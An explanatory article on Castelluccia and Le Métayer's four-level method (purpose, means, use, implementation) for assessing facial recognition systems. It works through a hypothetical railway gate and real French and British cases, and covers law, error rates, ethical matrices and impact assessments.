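# Castelluccia and Le Métayer's method for analysing the impacts of facial recognition

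## What the report is and the dispute it entered

Facial recognition software links two images of faces by comparing measurements extracted from them. In 2019 and 2020 Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer, computer scientists at Inria, the French national research institute for computing, set out a method for judging whether a facial recognition system should go into service. The analyst examines, in order, the system's purpose, the means chosen to achieve it, the use of facial recognition itself, and the particular implementation, and compares each with its alternatives.

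Castelluccia and Le Métayer wrote the report in response to problems they saw in the public debate about facial recognition. In the English version, *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* (2020), they observe that people often mix claims about the technology in general with claims about one application or one technical choice, and do not always separate facts from political opinions. For instance, a complaint that a camera misreads dark-skinned faces calls for a different answer from a complaint about living under cameras at all. Castelluccia and Le Métayer take no side on the technology. They offer the method for a general public debate, which they think could end in a total or partial ban, and, if it does not, for the study of individual projects.

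### The authors and the versions of the text

Castelluccia and Le Métayer both came to facial recognition from research on privacy. Le Métayer had co-written a 2014 paper on how to hold organisations to account for their handling of personal data. In 2019 the two wrote *Understanding algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the European Parliament on the benefits and risks of systems that make or support decisions about people. They also co-wrote *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (2022), a survey of European practice, with Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues.

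The method exists in three versions. The French original came out at Inria's Grenoble centre in 2019. Its full title is *Analyse des impacts de la reconnaissance faciale - Quelques éléments de méthode* ("Analysis of the impacts of facial recognition: some elements of method"), according to the reading list for the Université de Montpellier's *Bar des sciences* (2021). The English Inria report followed in 2020 with the subtitle *Towards a Rigorous Methodology*. Its notes cite a New York Times article of 18 January 2020 on Clearview, a company that built a face database from pictures on the web, so the report is more than a translation of the 2019 text.

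The shortest version is Castelluccia and Le Métayer's *Position Paper* (2020), fifteen pages in the proceedings of the Annual Privacy Forum, a European conference on data protection. Its abstract presents the same four levels and refers readers to the Inria report for more detail, especially on ethical matrices, which are tables with stakeholders as rows and kinds of impact as columns.

### How facial recognition works

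Facial recognition software finds the face in a camera image or uploaded photograph, measures features such as the distance between the eyes or the shape of the chin, and converts the measurements into a mathematical representation called a template. It then compares that template with others. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) describes the same sequence of extraction and comparison in *Facial recognition technology* (2019).

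In most uses of facial recognition, somebody must have stored the reference face beforehand. OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology office, says in *Facial Recognition* (2019) that a system can recognise only a person who is already "enrolled" in the database. Castelluccia and Le Métayer therefore treat a system as two components, the image processing and the database or databases, and they complain that risk analyses often look only at the image processing.

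The comparison yields a probability, and the system reports a match when that probability exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, where the system flags an innocent passer-by, but more false negatives, where it misses a wanted person. A lower threshold has the opposite effect.

The Inria report sorts the uses by two numbers: how many people appear in the captured images, and how many are in the database.

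- **Authentication (1:1)** checks that a face matches the one recorded for a claimed identity. A phone does this when it compares its owner's face with the photograph stored on the device.
- **Identification (1:N or N:M)** searches a database for the identity of one face, or of many faces captured together. Police who compare one suspect's photograph with a file of wanted persons are doing the first. A system that checks every face on the street cameras against that file is doing the second. The authors also imagine an extreme case, augmented reality glasses that put a name to everyone in view, with the whole population as the database.
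- **Tracking (1:0)** follows the same face across several images, with or without knowing whose it is. Security staff can follow a pickpocket from camera to camera this way and need no database of photographs.

It also matters when a system searches and where the photographs are stored. A live system can search for a lost child in a passing crowd, while a retrospective one lets investigators search recorded footage after a crime. A police file of wanted persons is a central database, whereas a photograph on an identity card or a phone is stored locally and can stay under its holder's control. Central databases generally bring extra risks of hacking and leaks, which grow with the number of people involved.

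These choices are independent of one another. In one of the report's examples, a door reads an employee's badge and then compares the employee's face with the photograph stored centrally under that badge. This is authentication, which people usually regard as the mildest form of facial recognition, but it still needs a central database of faces.

### Why a face differs from a fingerprint or a cookie

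Castelluccia and Le Métayer begin by pointing out that people can delete a cookie or replace a phone but cannot change their face, "at least not easily". They are right to qualify the claim, because specialists disagree about it. At a colloquium in the French National Assembly on 19 December 2019, the lawyer Annabelle Richard said that the software relies on points of the face that even cosmetic surgery cannot alter. Corinne Murcia-Judy, of the identity company Surys, answered that people can modify a face, and that fraudsters already use morphing, which blends two people's photographs into one. The think tank Renaissance Numérique published the proceedings as *Reconnaissance faciale* (2020).

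The second reason is that a camera can capture a face remotely, cheaply and without the person's knowledge, whereas taking a fingerprint normally requires contact with a finger. Most countries have already installed the cameras. Consent then loses most of its meaning, because passers-by who see a sign announcing video surveillance can only refuse by staying out of the area.

The third reason is that facial recognition can start from photographs that governments and companies already gathered for other purposes, whereas other biometric systems have to begin by collecting fingerprints or iris scans. The Inria report cites a 2016 study by Georgetown University's law school, which found that databases open to the FBI, including driving licence files, held pictures of half of American adults. In France, a state database called TES stores the photograph of anyone who applies for an identity card.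 Whoever builds a new system may therefore start with most of a population already enrolled, without having asked them.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer also cite uneven error rates and the sensitivity of the databases. Errors are a weaker reason to treat faces as a special case, because error rates change over time. At the colloquium, Vincent Bouatou of IDEMIA, a French supplier, said that error rates were halving every year. Salwa Toko, who chaired the government's advisory council on digital affairs, said that recognition rates for black women were extremely low and that she had experienced this herself. Both could be right. But permanence, capture at a distance and ready-made databases would worry people just as much if the software never made a mistake. The Inria report quotes FRA making a similar point, that several concerns about fundamental rights would remain even if there were no errors.

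### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The template that software extracts from a holiday photograph meets this definition, but the photograph by itself does not.

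Article 9 prohibits the processing of biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless one of ten exceptions applies, including explicit consent, vital interests, substantial public interest and scientific research. Richard told the colloquium that this had greatly changed French practice. Before 2018, an organisation had to ask the CNIL, the French data protection authority, for permission. Now it must judge its own project, carry out the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that EU law requires before high-risk processing of personal data, and consult the CNIL if serious risks remain. A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers the police.

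The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above these rules and protects privacy and personal data in Articles 7 and 8. Article 52 allows a limit on these rights only if it has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and genuinely serves a general interest or protects the rights of others. The limit must also be *necessary*, meaning that nothing less intrusive would achieve the aim equally well, and *proportionate*, meaning that the harm to rights is not excessive for the benefit.

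Suppose a company wants to keep strangers out of its offices. If badges do this just as well, scanning faces fails the necessity test, and the analysis can stop. If nothing else works as well, the company must still show that keeping strangers out is worth scanning everyone who comes in.

In *Facial recognition*, a post of 28 October 2019, Wojciech Wiewiórowski argued for applying these tests strictly. He was then Assistant Supervisor at the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority. He wrote that deeper interference must meet a stricter test of necessity, and that efficiency and convenience are not enough to meet it (Wiewiórowski, 2019). He also doubted that consent could justify surveillance of public spaces, because people who need to use a street cannot opt out. The lawyer Étienne Drouard reached a similar view at the colloquium for a different reason.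 He said that public liberties belong to the social contract, so society has to decide about them, and individual consent is the worst way to do it.

### The dispute of 2018 to 2020

In December 2018 Christian Estrosi, the mayor of Nice, complained in *Le Monde* that he had software that could find dangerous people anywhere in his city but could not use it. He asked whether people should die in the name of individual freedoms when the technology to prevent it exists. The same year, the CNIL had called for a democratic debate on new uses of video cameras, warning of a growing feeling of surveillance and the loss of the freedom to come and go anonymously.

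Supporters and opponents of facial recognition both acted before that debate took place. The city of Nice tested the technology at its carnival in February 2019, and the French government prepared ALICEM, a phone application that would use it to create digital identities. San Francisco barred its municipal services, including the police, from using facial recognition, and other American cities followed.

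In his post that autumn, Wiewiórowski suspected that promoters of facial recognition were offering a solution to a problem that did not exist. He wanted the EU to decide first whether a democratic society could ever permit the technology, and to consider safeguards only if it could. In *Putting the Brakes on Swift and Sweeping Adoption of Facial Recognition Technologies*, the American lawyer Kardell (2019) reduced his advice to the rule that one should not go ahead when the way is unclear.

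Castelluccia and Le Métayer draw on the post more than once and present its author's views as slightly firmer than they were. They say he considers authentication, including border checks, reasonable, but he wrote that such uses "may seem uncontroversial at a first sight". They also quote him as saying that focusing on privacy issues would be a mistake, but he wrote that it would be a mistake to focus *only* on them.

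Three days after the post, the British regulator also issued an opinion. According to *UK's Information Commissioner Issues Opinion on Use of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, Commissioner Elizabeth Denham had investigated trials by the London and South Wales police and urged forces to slow down and justify what they were doing.

By December the French positions were far apart. At the colloquium, the deputy Didier Baichère wanted parliament to wait for the results of a scientific experiment and a consultation of citizens before taking a position. Dominique Legrand, head of the video surveillance trade association, accused the CNIL of behaving like a "sniper" and said that two of his members had lost their orders after one of its opinions reached the press. Drouard thought a new law would only create exceptions to rules that were already complete.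 Richard had counted five French texts that expressly authorised facial recognition and twenty-five on digitised images that excluded or forbade it. On the day of the colloquium, a group of associations, companies and trade unions published an *Open Letter* (2019) asking parliament and the government to ban all use of facial recognition for security and surveillance.

### The CNIL paper and what the Inria report adds

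The CNIL had published its own contribution on 15 November 2019. In the English summary, *Facial recognition* (2019), the authority aims to explain the technology, its risks and the law, and to clarify its own role in any experiments. It rejects blanket conclusions and wants each use considered separately, because unlocking a phone raises different issues from picking a face out of a crowd. It had already applied the law this way, accepting facial recognition at airport borders and refusing it for controlling pupils' access to schools.

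Inside Privacy's *French Supervisory Authority Publishes Guidance on Facial Recognition* describes the paper as guidance mainly for public authorities that wanted to experiment with facial recognition. These authorities had to show that they needed highly reliable authentication and that less intrusive means would not be enough.

The CNIL's paper overlaps considerably with Castelluccia and Le Métayer's report. The CNIL also called its paper a contribution "in terms of method", and it shared their worry about systemic risk, the risk that widespread facial recognition poses to society beyond the effects of any one system. It feared that uses might gradually accumulate and change society without anyone having made a political choice.

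Castelluccia and Le Métayer call their report complementary to the CNIL's work. The CNIL sets out the legal framework and the tests that a project must pass, while they leave the law largely aside and supply a procedure covering what to examine first, what to compare it with, and what kind of evidence supports each argument. The European Commission and FRA were both calling for impact assessments of facial recognition, but in their view a method for carrying them out was still lacking. Their analysis also covers more than a DPIA, since it weighs benefits as well as risks and considers fairness and well-being as well as personal data.

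The procedure lets people identify what an objection is about. The CNIL criticised both ALICEM and the school gates. It objected to facial recognition itself at the schools, because a badge would be enough, but its objection to ALICEM was that people had no other way to sign up. The government could fix that without giving up the technology.

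## The four levels of analysis, worked through an example

Castelluccia and Le Métayer explain their method with an invented example in which a railway proposes to prevent terrorist attacks on trains by checking travellers' faces at the entrance to the platforms. The analyst examines the project in four steps, moving to the next only if the project passes the current one. If the purpose is unacceptable, for example, there is no need to assess the cameras. The analyst can also return to an earlier step when a finding leads the railway to change its plans.

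At every level, the analyst describes the project as precisely as possible, lists its good and bad effects on everyone concerned (an ethical matrix can help), judges how severe, likely and reversible those effects are, and looks for alternatives. Citizens should help to identify and judge the effects, while technical experts specify the system and propose other options. The organisation behind the project has to justify its choices.

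### Level one: the purpose

At the first level, the analyst asks whether the railway's aim is legitimate, leaving aside how the railway would pursue it. This means asking whether the aim is lawful, whose interests it serves and whether it is a priority. Preventing a terrorist attack easily passes this test, but identifying demonstrators might well fail it, in which case the project ends.

Few projects have such openly objectionable aims, so most of the work at this level is making the purpose precise. An optional login for the tax office's website raises little concern, but the same login would threaten online anonymity if many sites made it compulsory. Similarly, a system that searches for "wanted persons" may be used to find an escaped criminal, a runaway child or a missing adult. The legal requirement that a limit on rights must serve a general interest or protect the rights of others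 applies at this level.

The British Transport Police's 2026 test of live facial recognition at London stations is a real example of why the stated purpose matters. According to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026), the force was looking for people wanted by the police or the courts, including some who may have breached bail conditions. This aim is more modest than preventing terrorism, but a police list suits it much better.

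### Level two: the means

In the invented project, the gate opens if the traveller's face matches a photograph linked to a valid ticket and neither the photograph nor the traveller's identity is in a police database. The analyst assumes that this check always works and asks whether it would prevent an attack.

The facial recognition system would not stop a malicious railway employee or subcontractor, or an attacker who has bought a ticket and is unknown to the police. Better cameras would not change this. Castelluccia and Le Métayer conclude that the railway must choose a different means or abandon the project.

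They call the means "ineffective", which is too strong, because the gates would still turn away known suspects. Elsewhere they say the expected benefit is low, which is fairer. The analyst must then weigh this small benefit against the effects on all travellers, who might feel safer but would also feel watched and could no longer travel anonymously. The analyst must also consider how many people are in the police database, why they were added, and whether access requires a judge's permission. Proportionality is therefore considered at level two, well before anyone has chosen a technology.

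Whether facial recognition is necessary depends on how it compares with other means. The railway could X-ray luggage and send passengers through security gates, as airports do. This could catch an attacker unknown to the police, and travellers would remain anonymous, but they would probably queue for longer. An employee who bypassed the gates would escape this check as well, so the alternative is better but still incomplete. In a real analysis, Castelluccia and Le Métayer would want studies to support such comparisons.

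The same kind of check can pass when the purpose is different. If a company wants to admit only a few authorised employees to a restricted area, it needs a list of those employees. ALICEM, the French government's digital identity app, also passes level two. Its users had to prove their identity with something they owned, their passport, and something they were, their face. Security specialists have long combined proofs in this way.

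### Level three: the use of facial recognition

The analyst now assumes that the software makes no errors and has no bias, and that its databases are secure, then asks whether the railway should still use it. This sets aside every objection that better engineering could remove. The remaining objections include the loss of anonymity and the risk that the gates would spread to buses, cinemas and shopping centres.

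Flawless software would carry out the railway's check very well, but other methods might too. Staff could look up the traveller's reservation and compare the photograph with the traveller, or scan a QR code that brings up the photograph. Either method would make boarding slower and probably more expensive. Biometric Update's *Railway companies look to digital IDs, facial biometrics and blockchain for ticketing* describes a test of a similar method, in which passengers on French high-speed trains show a QR code in the France Identité app and the inspector sees their name and date of birth. This replaces only one of the invented gate's two checks, since the inspector does not consult a police list.

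The necessity test rules out facial recognition if one of these methods works as well. Otherwise the analyst has to decide whether faster boarding justifies the extra intrusion, which is a question of proportionality. The answer depends partly on scale. Castelluccia and Le Métayer cite the British regulator's view that a search for known suspects, limited in time and place, is easier to justify than permanent and indiscriminate scanning.

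One real case is the trial of facial recognition gates at two French high schools, in Nice and Marseille, which the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur authorised on 14 December 2018. About a hundred pupils had volunteered, according to *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, a written question from the deputy Jean-Luc Mélenchon to the interior minister. The CNIL opposed the trial in October 2019. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019) quotes its opinion that the gates, which concerned mostly minors and served only to speed up and secure entry, were neither necessary nor proportionate.

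The CNIL thought badges would be enough, an objection that would hold even if the software were perfect. The region could have replied that badges work less well because pupils can lend them to each other. On 27 February 2020, the administrative court in Marseille annulled the project's authorisation, partly because the region had not shown that badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be insufficient.

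### How the wording of the means moves the boundary

Castelluccia and Le Métayer define the means as a strategy described without reference to any particular technology. The railway's means requires a *face* to correspond to a *photograph*. This wording technically respects the definition, because an inspector can compare the two by eye. But it decides in advance much of what level three is supposed to examine, because it rules out alternatives to facial recognition that don't compare faces, such as a PIN or a fingerprint reader.

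If the railway had proposed to admit only people who hold a valid ticket and are not on a police list, PINs and fingerprint readers would be alternatives to facial recognition at level three. In the schools example, too, the level depends on how the means is defined. *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* places the CNIL's objection at level three, which is correct if the means is to check that everyone who enters is a pupil, because a badge is another technology for doing so. If the means is to check that every face belongs to a pupil, a badge is a different means and the objection belongs at level two.

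A careful analyst will consider the badge at one level or the other. But the organisation behind the project usually describes the means, and it can word the description so that facial recognition has almost no alternatives at level three. To prevent this, the description should state what the check must establish, such as the right to board, without specifying how.

The distinction between levels three and four is also unclear. Castelluccia and Le Métayer ask at level three whether a system needs a central database, but they criticise ALICEM at level four for sending users' videos to a government server.

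### Level four: the implementation

At the last level, the analyst stops assuming that the software is perfect and studies the system the railway would install. The analyst measures its errors, overall and for different groups, and tests whether somebody could fool it or break into its databases. The analyst also asks whether independent experts can inspect the system, whether people can get an explanation when it misidentifies them, what it costs, and whether it makes the railway dependent on a foreign supplier. A failure at this level may be temporary, because facial recognition might be acceptable if a future product met requirements that no existing product meets.

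The CNIL objected that ALICEM users had no other way to sign up and so did not consent freely. This objection belongs at this level because offering an alternative would resolve it. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, disagreed with the CNIL. In November 2020 it dismissed a challenge by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net because people could reach the same public services through another login system, FranceConnect.

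Offering an alternative does not always make consent free. The Marseille court also found that a signed form was not enough to guarantee the pupils' free consent, because the schools had authority over them. The pupils were volunteers, so they already had an alternative. In Edition Multimédi@'s *Pour la reconnaissance faciale à distance ou locale, les enjeux éthiques* (2020), Winston Maxwell and David Bounie of Télécom Paris cite the judgment to support the general point that consent is not free when a person in authority asks for it.

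ALICEM also had a security weakness. It compared the passport photograph with a video that users took of themselves, on the assumption that only the passport's owner could make such a video in real time. Castelluccia and Le Métayer doubted this assumption because of face-swapping software, and wrote that recognition systems accept fake videos "with a probability of more than 84%".

That figure comes from an experiment in Korshunov and Marcel's *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing* (2019). They chose 16 pairs of similar-looking people, used open-source software to put each person's face on the other's videos, and tested two well-known recognition systems on the results. The systems made almost no errors on genuine videos, but they accepted 85.62% and 95.00% of the better fakes.

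This was good reason to worry about ALICEM, but it does not show how likely an attacker was to fool it. Korshunov and Marcel did not test the app, their pairs already looked alike, and neither recognition system included a detector for fakes. The best detector they tried had an error rate of about 9% on the better fakes. An attacker would also have needed the victim's passport.

The government never launched ALICEM for general use. In April 2022 it repealed the decree behind the app and authorised a successor, France Identité, which passengers can now show on trains. France Identité reads the chip in the holder's identity card and asks for a code instead of using facial recognition.

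### Thresholds and false alarms

Castelluccia and Le Métayer treat the score that a system compares with its confidence threshold as a probability. They report that Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% for police use of its Rekognition software and 80% for less critical uses. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the main public tests of facial recognition, warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that similarity scores are not probabilities and that each developer has its own scale. For example, some British police systems use a threshold of 0.6, which does not mean that a match has a 60% chance of being correct.

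Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200,000 travellers pass through the gates in a day and that 20 of them are on the police list. The system detects 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It raises 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve is right. Most alerts are false because the low false alarm rate applies to almost 200,000 travellers who are not on the list.

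A false alarm rate of 0.1% is plausible. According to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, the British government set it as the target for a trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces and raised no false alerts.

Better detection would hardly improve the result. *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (ID Tech, 2024) reports that NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at the same false alarm rate of 0.1%. With this software, the railway would catch all 20 people on the list and still stop about 200 others.

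A lower false alarm rate makes a much larger difference. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the London Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%.

| Assumed rates for 200,000 travellers, 20 of them listed | Correct alerts | Listed people missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 18 | 2 | about 200 |
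| 99.85% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 20 | 0 | about 200 |
| 90% detected, 0.0003% false alarms | 18 | 2 | fewer than 1 |

The London figures do not include wanted people who walked past the cameras unrecognised, and the police have no easy way to count them. A very low false alarm rate also does not make the alerts useful if nobody on the list turns up. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a statement by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.0003%, the same as the Metropolitan Police's.

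A false alert can harm the person it flags. Police stopped Shaun Thompson at London Bridge in 2024 after a wrong match and held him for about 30 minutes, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. In the invented railway, missed matches would matter too, because the gates also search for each traveller's reservation. If the gates missed 0.15% of valid reservations, they would shut out 300 paying passengers a day.

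### What current tests show

Castelluccia and Le Métayer's 2020 statement that the performance of most facial recognition systems was "quite limited" is out of date for good photographs. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) came first in most of the search scenarios in NIST's latest round, including one with 12 million people in the database. On the border test, IDEMIA made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

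Authentication is easier still, because the software compares a face with only one other. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a program ranked only 112th failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person, at a setting that allows one false match in a million.

These are laboratory results. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A traveller who stops at a gate comes closer to those conditions than someone crossing a station concourse, so Castelluccia and Le Métayer's demand for on-site measurements still makes sense.

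Some products also still have much higher error rates for some groups than for others. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, and at that threshold it may confuse members of one group far more often than members of another. In NIST's examples from December 2025, one algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another kept the differences within a factor of three. Part of the gap arises because the test database contained over three times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances of a false match, but that cannot explain a factor of 200. A railway therefore needs results for the algorithm it intends to buy, preferably from tests on a database like its own.

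### Accountability

Accurate and fair software can still be misused. Castelluccia and Le Métayer argue that no technical measure can guarantee that nobody will misuse captured images. They also observe that opponents of cameras often regard the operator as a possible adversary, while supporters may think only of outside attackers. Analysts should state whether they treat the operator as a possible adversary.

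The safeguards they demand are therefore mostly ways of checking on the operator:

- The operator must securely record every use of the data, its purpose and the proof that somebody authorised it.
- Precise rules must govern how a person enters the database, how that person can contest it, and when the operator may combine the database with others.
- The operator must provide guarantees about the quality of the algorithms, including their accuracy and lack of bias.
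- A competent independent body must oversee all this and keep citizens and others concerned informed.
- Sanctions must be heavy enough to deter violations.

Some police forces already publish part of this information. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows that on 5 January 2026 officers in the city centre used a list of 9,340 people and scanned 7,397 faces. They received eight alerts, all correct, and made three arrests. Anyone can calculate error rates from this register, but it has no column for the reasons people were put on the list.

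Rules achieve little unless somebody checks that people follow them. In France, only specially authorised officers may search the criminal records database TAJ by face, and only during an investigation. Biometric Update's *French police use of real-time facial recognition comes under scrutiny* describes an investigation by the news outlet Disclose, which found that police were photographing people with their work phones during identity checks and searching TAJ on the spot. A log of the authorisation for each search would expose this practice if an independent body read it and could punish those responsible.

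## Weighing evidence, alternatives and the case for a ban

People who work through the four levels will disagree about facts as well as values. In *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition*, Castelluccia and Le Métayer therefore want the debate to establish what kind of support each argument has. They distinguish three classes:

- Measurements or widely accepted studies already support the argument. Their example is that algorithms can be biased.
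- Nobody has studied the argument enough, but a test is possible. Their example is that facial recognition helps the police.
- The argument rests on a political or subjective position, which no experiment can settle. They give an example from each side: that strict rules would harm innovation, and that the state should ban even trials because a hidden police would inevitably use the technology.

Sorting arguments this way is difficult. Castelluccia and Le Métayer support the claim about bias by citing a 2016 ProPublica investigation of software that predicts reoffending, along with a published rejoinder to it. That software does not process faces, and the rejoinder shows the finding was in dispute. NIST's tests of facial recognition software on different demographic groups would have been better evidence.

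Castelluccia and Le Métayer cite two sources on the benefits to the police, an article by New York's police commissioner and a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Neither is a neutral test, so the claim belonged in the second class, and it largely still does. The London police's very accurate alerts in 2024–25 show that the software finds people on a list, but testing whether it reduces crime would require comparing similar areas with and without it.

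The examples of political arguments also contain predictions. Whether strict rules slow innovation is partly a question of fact, and so is whether a trial would lead to secret use by the police. Only the rest, such as how much innovation is worth a loss of privacy, is a matter of values. An analyst should separate the predictions from the value judgements before classifying such arguments, or people could protect a doubtful prediction from scrutiny by calling it political.

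### Comparing with what already exists

Castelluccia and Le Métayer want a system's benefits and risks measured against alternatives, because a system that looks good or bad in isolation can look quite different when compared with other options. People usually compare a project with the situation before it, often without saying so, but that situation has its own risks.

Many streets already have cameras, with operators watching live or investigators searching the footage later. An analysis of facial recognition on those cameras must compare the software with these people. Castelluccia and Le Métayer say that several studies have revealed serious abuses by human operators, although the only source they cite for this is a paper on police use of face recognition. Software might reduce such abuses, or at least leave a record of them, if the operator has to log every search.

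The comparison can also lead to an objection to video surveillance itself. If the analyst finds that any use of the images poses a disproportionate risk, whether a person or a program examines them, banning facial recognition would not remove that risk.

### The ethical matrix

Castelluccia and Le Métayer suggest collecting a project's effects in an ethical matrix, a tool that Ben Mepham devised for bioethics and others have since used for food and energy. Its columns are usually well-being, autonomy and fairness. Privacy can go in any of these columns or have its own.

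The table below lists effects that Castelluccia and Le Métayer mention, some for the railway's gates and others for facial recognition systems generally. A plus marks a benefit and a minus a harm.

| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | + faster boarding; + some feel safer; − others feel less safe or watched; − trouble when a gate malfunctions | − no anonymous travel | − more errors for some groups |
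| Staff | − machines take over some tasks; +/− different contact with passengers | | |
| Company | + probably cheaper than manual checks; − cost of installation and upkeep | − dependence on a supplier | |
| Society | + a small gain in security | − less freedom of expression; − checks may spread to other places | − discrimination |

In a real analysis, the people listed in each row would help fill the empty cells. Staff might object, for example, that the gates also record staff movements. The table can also prompt the analyst to add a row for children or elderly people, whose interests differ from those of an average passenger.

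The matrix does not record how likely or severe an effect is, so counting its signs would be a mistake. Faster boarding would help many travellers a little, and a wrong match might lead the police to detain one of them, but each effect gets a single sign. Castelluccia and Le Métayer leave the weighing to a final deliberation among all stakeholders, which could be a public consultation or a consensus conference.

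Deliberation has an advantage over a numerical score. If an analyst gave anonymity a weight of three and punctuality a weight of two, the result would look objective even though the choice of weights had decided it. In a deliberation, somebody has to argue openly that shorter queues justify the loss of anonymity.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer give no rule for deciding when stakeholders still disagree. They do not say whether a majority of passengers can outvote the minority that the software misidentifies more often, or whether the railway decides because it is paying. Arguably, parliaments and courts exist to settle such disputes. In that case the matrix helps prepare a decision, and its users should know beforehand who will make it.

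A second difficulty is that the matrix puts rights and conveniences side by side. *Impacts of the Use of Biometric and Behavioural Mass Surveillance Technologies*, a study published by the Greens/EFA political group in the European Parliament, treats some rights, such as the freedom to hold a belief, as absolute. If so, no benefit in another cell could make up for a violation. An analyst who accepts this needs to mark such entries as limits before the deliberation begins.

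### Two related assessments

The method overlaps with a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) but has a wider scope. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA to describe the processing of personal data, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and assess the risks to the people concerned. Castelluccia and Le Métayer add the DPIA as a fifth step after their four levels of analysis, which can supply much of its content. The DPIA must also establish the legal basis for the processing, which Castelluccia and Le Métayer do not cover.

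In the railway's case, a DPIA would cover the photographs, the police list and the harm to travellers. It would not normally assess whether the gates make the company dependent on a foreign supplier or whether luggage scanners would stop more attackers. In practice, DPIAs may be even narrower. The Greens/EFA study criticises them for often reducing necessity and proportionality to a check that the project complies with data protection law.

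A fundamental rights impact assessment covers all fundamental rights, including data protection. Becuywe (2020), in *Assessing the Use and Impact of Facial Recognition Technologies (CPDP 2020 Highlights)*, reports on a conference panel at which David Reichel of FRA called for these assessments to be separate from DPIAs. He mentioned non-discrimination, freedom of expression and association, and the right to good administration. He also said that without clear rules on who goes on a watch list, it was hard to tell whether a restriction of rights was lawful.

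Castelluccia and Le Métayer think their method can also help with fundamental rights assessments, because it sorts concerns about rights by cause, such as the system's purpose when it is used to watch a demonstration, or its implementation when it produces a wrongful match. But a fundamental rights assessment has to reach a legal conclusion. Their analysis also covers costs, comfort and jobs, and can lead to a lawful project being rejected because another would work better.

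### Field trials and the Nice carnival

Some claims in the second class need a trial in real conditions. Castelluccia and Le Métayer want an impact analysis of the trial itself, covering whether people can really consent, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how important the expected results are. The organisers must set a time limit and define the objectives, conditions, assumptions and criteria for success. Ideally, computer scientists and sociologists take part and an independent third party validates the trial.

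Castelluccia and Le Métayer add two conditions from the CNIL: nobody should prejudge a trial's outcome, and a trial must not serve to accustom people to intrusive surveillance. The CNIL also expected organisers to obtain consent for each device, according to Inside Privacy.

Castelluccia and Le Métayer call the Nice carnival test of February 2019 a "perfect counter-example", but they give no reasons and only link to the city's report. Lequesne Roth, Kimri and Legros (2020) describe the test in *La Reconnaissance Faciale dans l’espace public*. On 16, 19 and 20 February, the city ran France's first experiment with facial recognition on a public street, using software from the Israeli company AnyVision. City employees volunteered as test subjects, and nearly 5,000 people passed through the gates. In one scenario, the software checked whether people were allowed to enter, one at a time. In the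 other, it looked for a person in a moving crowd, and the city's camera control room alerted officers on the ground.

The test met some of the conditions. It was short, and *Safe City Project in Nice*, an article on the research site AI-Regulation.com, describes information boards, leaflets and coloured bracelets for visitors who consented. But Ville de Nice's *Mentions d'information* (2019), the notice to the public, gives the very broad aim of helping to evaluate the impact and effectiveness of facial recognition for prevention, security and the protection of human life. Ville de Nice's *Bilan Reconnaissance Faciale*, the report on the results, states that the software supplier, Confidentia, had proposed the experiment.

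Outsiders also had little time to scrutinise the test. Nice-Premium (2019), a local news site, reports that the city's letter to the CNIL was dated 1 February and that only one meeting followed. The mayor then claimed that the CNIL had authorised the test. The CNIL replied publicly that it no longer issued such authorisations and regretted the haste.

The city declared the test a success because the software had recognised all 50 people in its sample and told identical twins apart. With a sample this small, the result is compatible with software that misses about one in seventeen of the people it should find. At a miss rate of 5.8%, the chance of no misses in 50 independent attempts is still 5% (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). The result also doesn't measure false alarms, and volunteers have no reason to hide their faces as a wanted person might.

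These limits make the trial's results unconvincing, even if the law caused them, as the city claimed. The city could use only part of one carnival entrance, and it argued that measuring the technology's value in real conditions was almost impossible without legislation on trials. This is a fair point. The CNIL had said that consent could not be the legal basis for real police use, so the city could test only people who agreed.

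The CNIL viewed the carnival test more favourably than the phrase "perfect counter-example" suggests. Biometric Update's *French regulator clarifies facial recognition position* reports that the CNIL cited the voluntary test as an acceptable practice. However, *La CNIL refuse l'installation de caméras à comparaison faciale dans des lycées*, from INA, the French broadcasting archive, reports that the CNIL was sceptical of the results.

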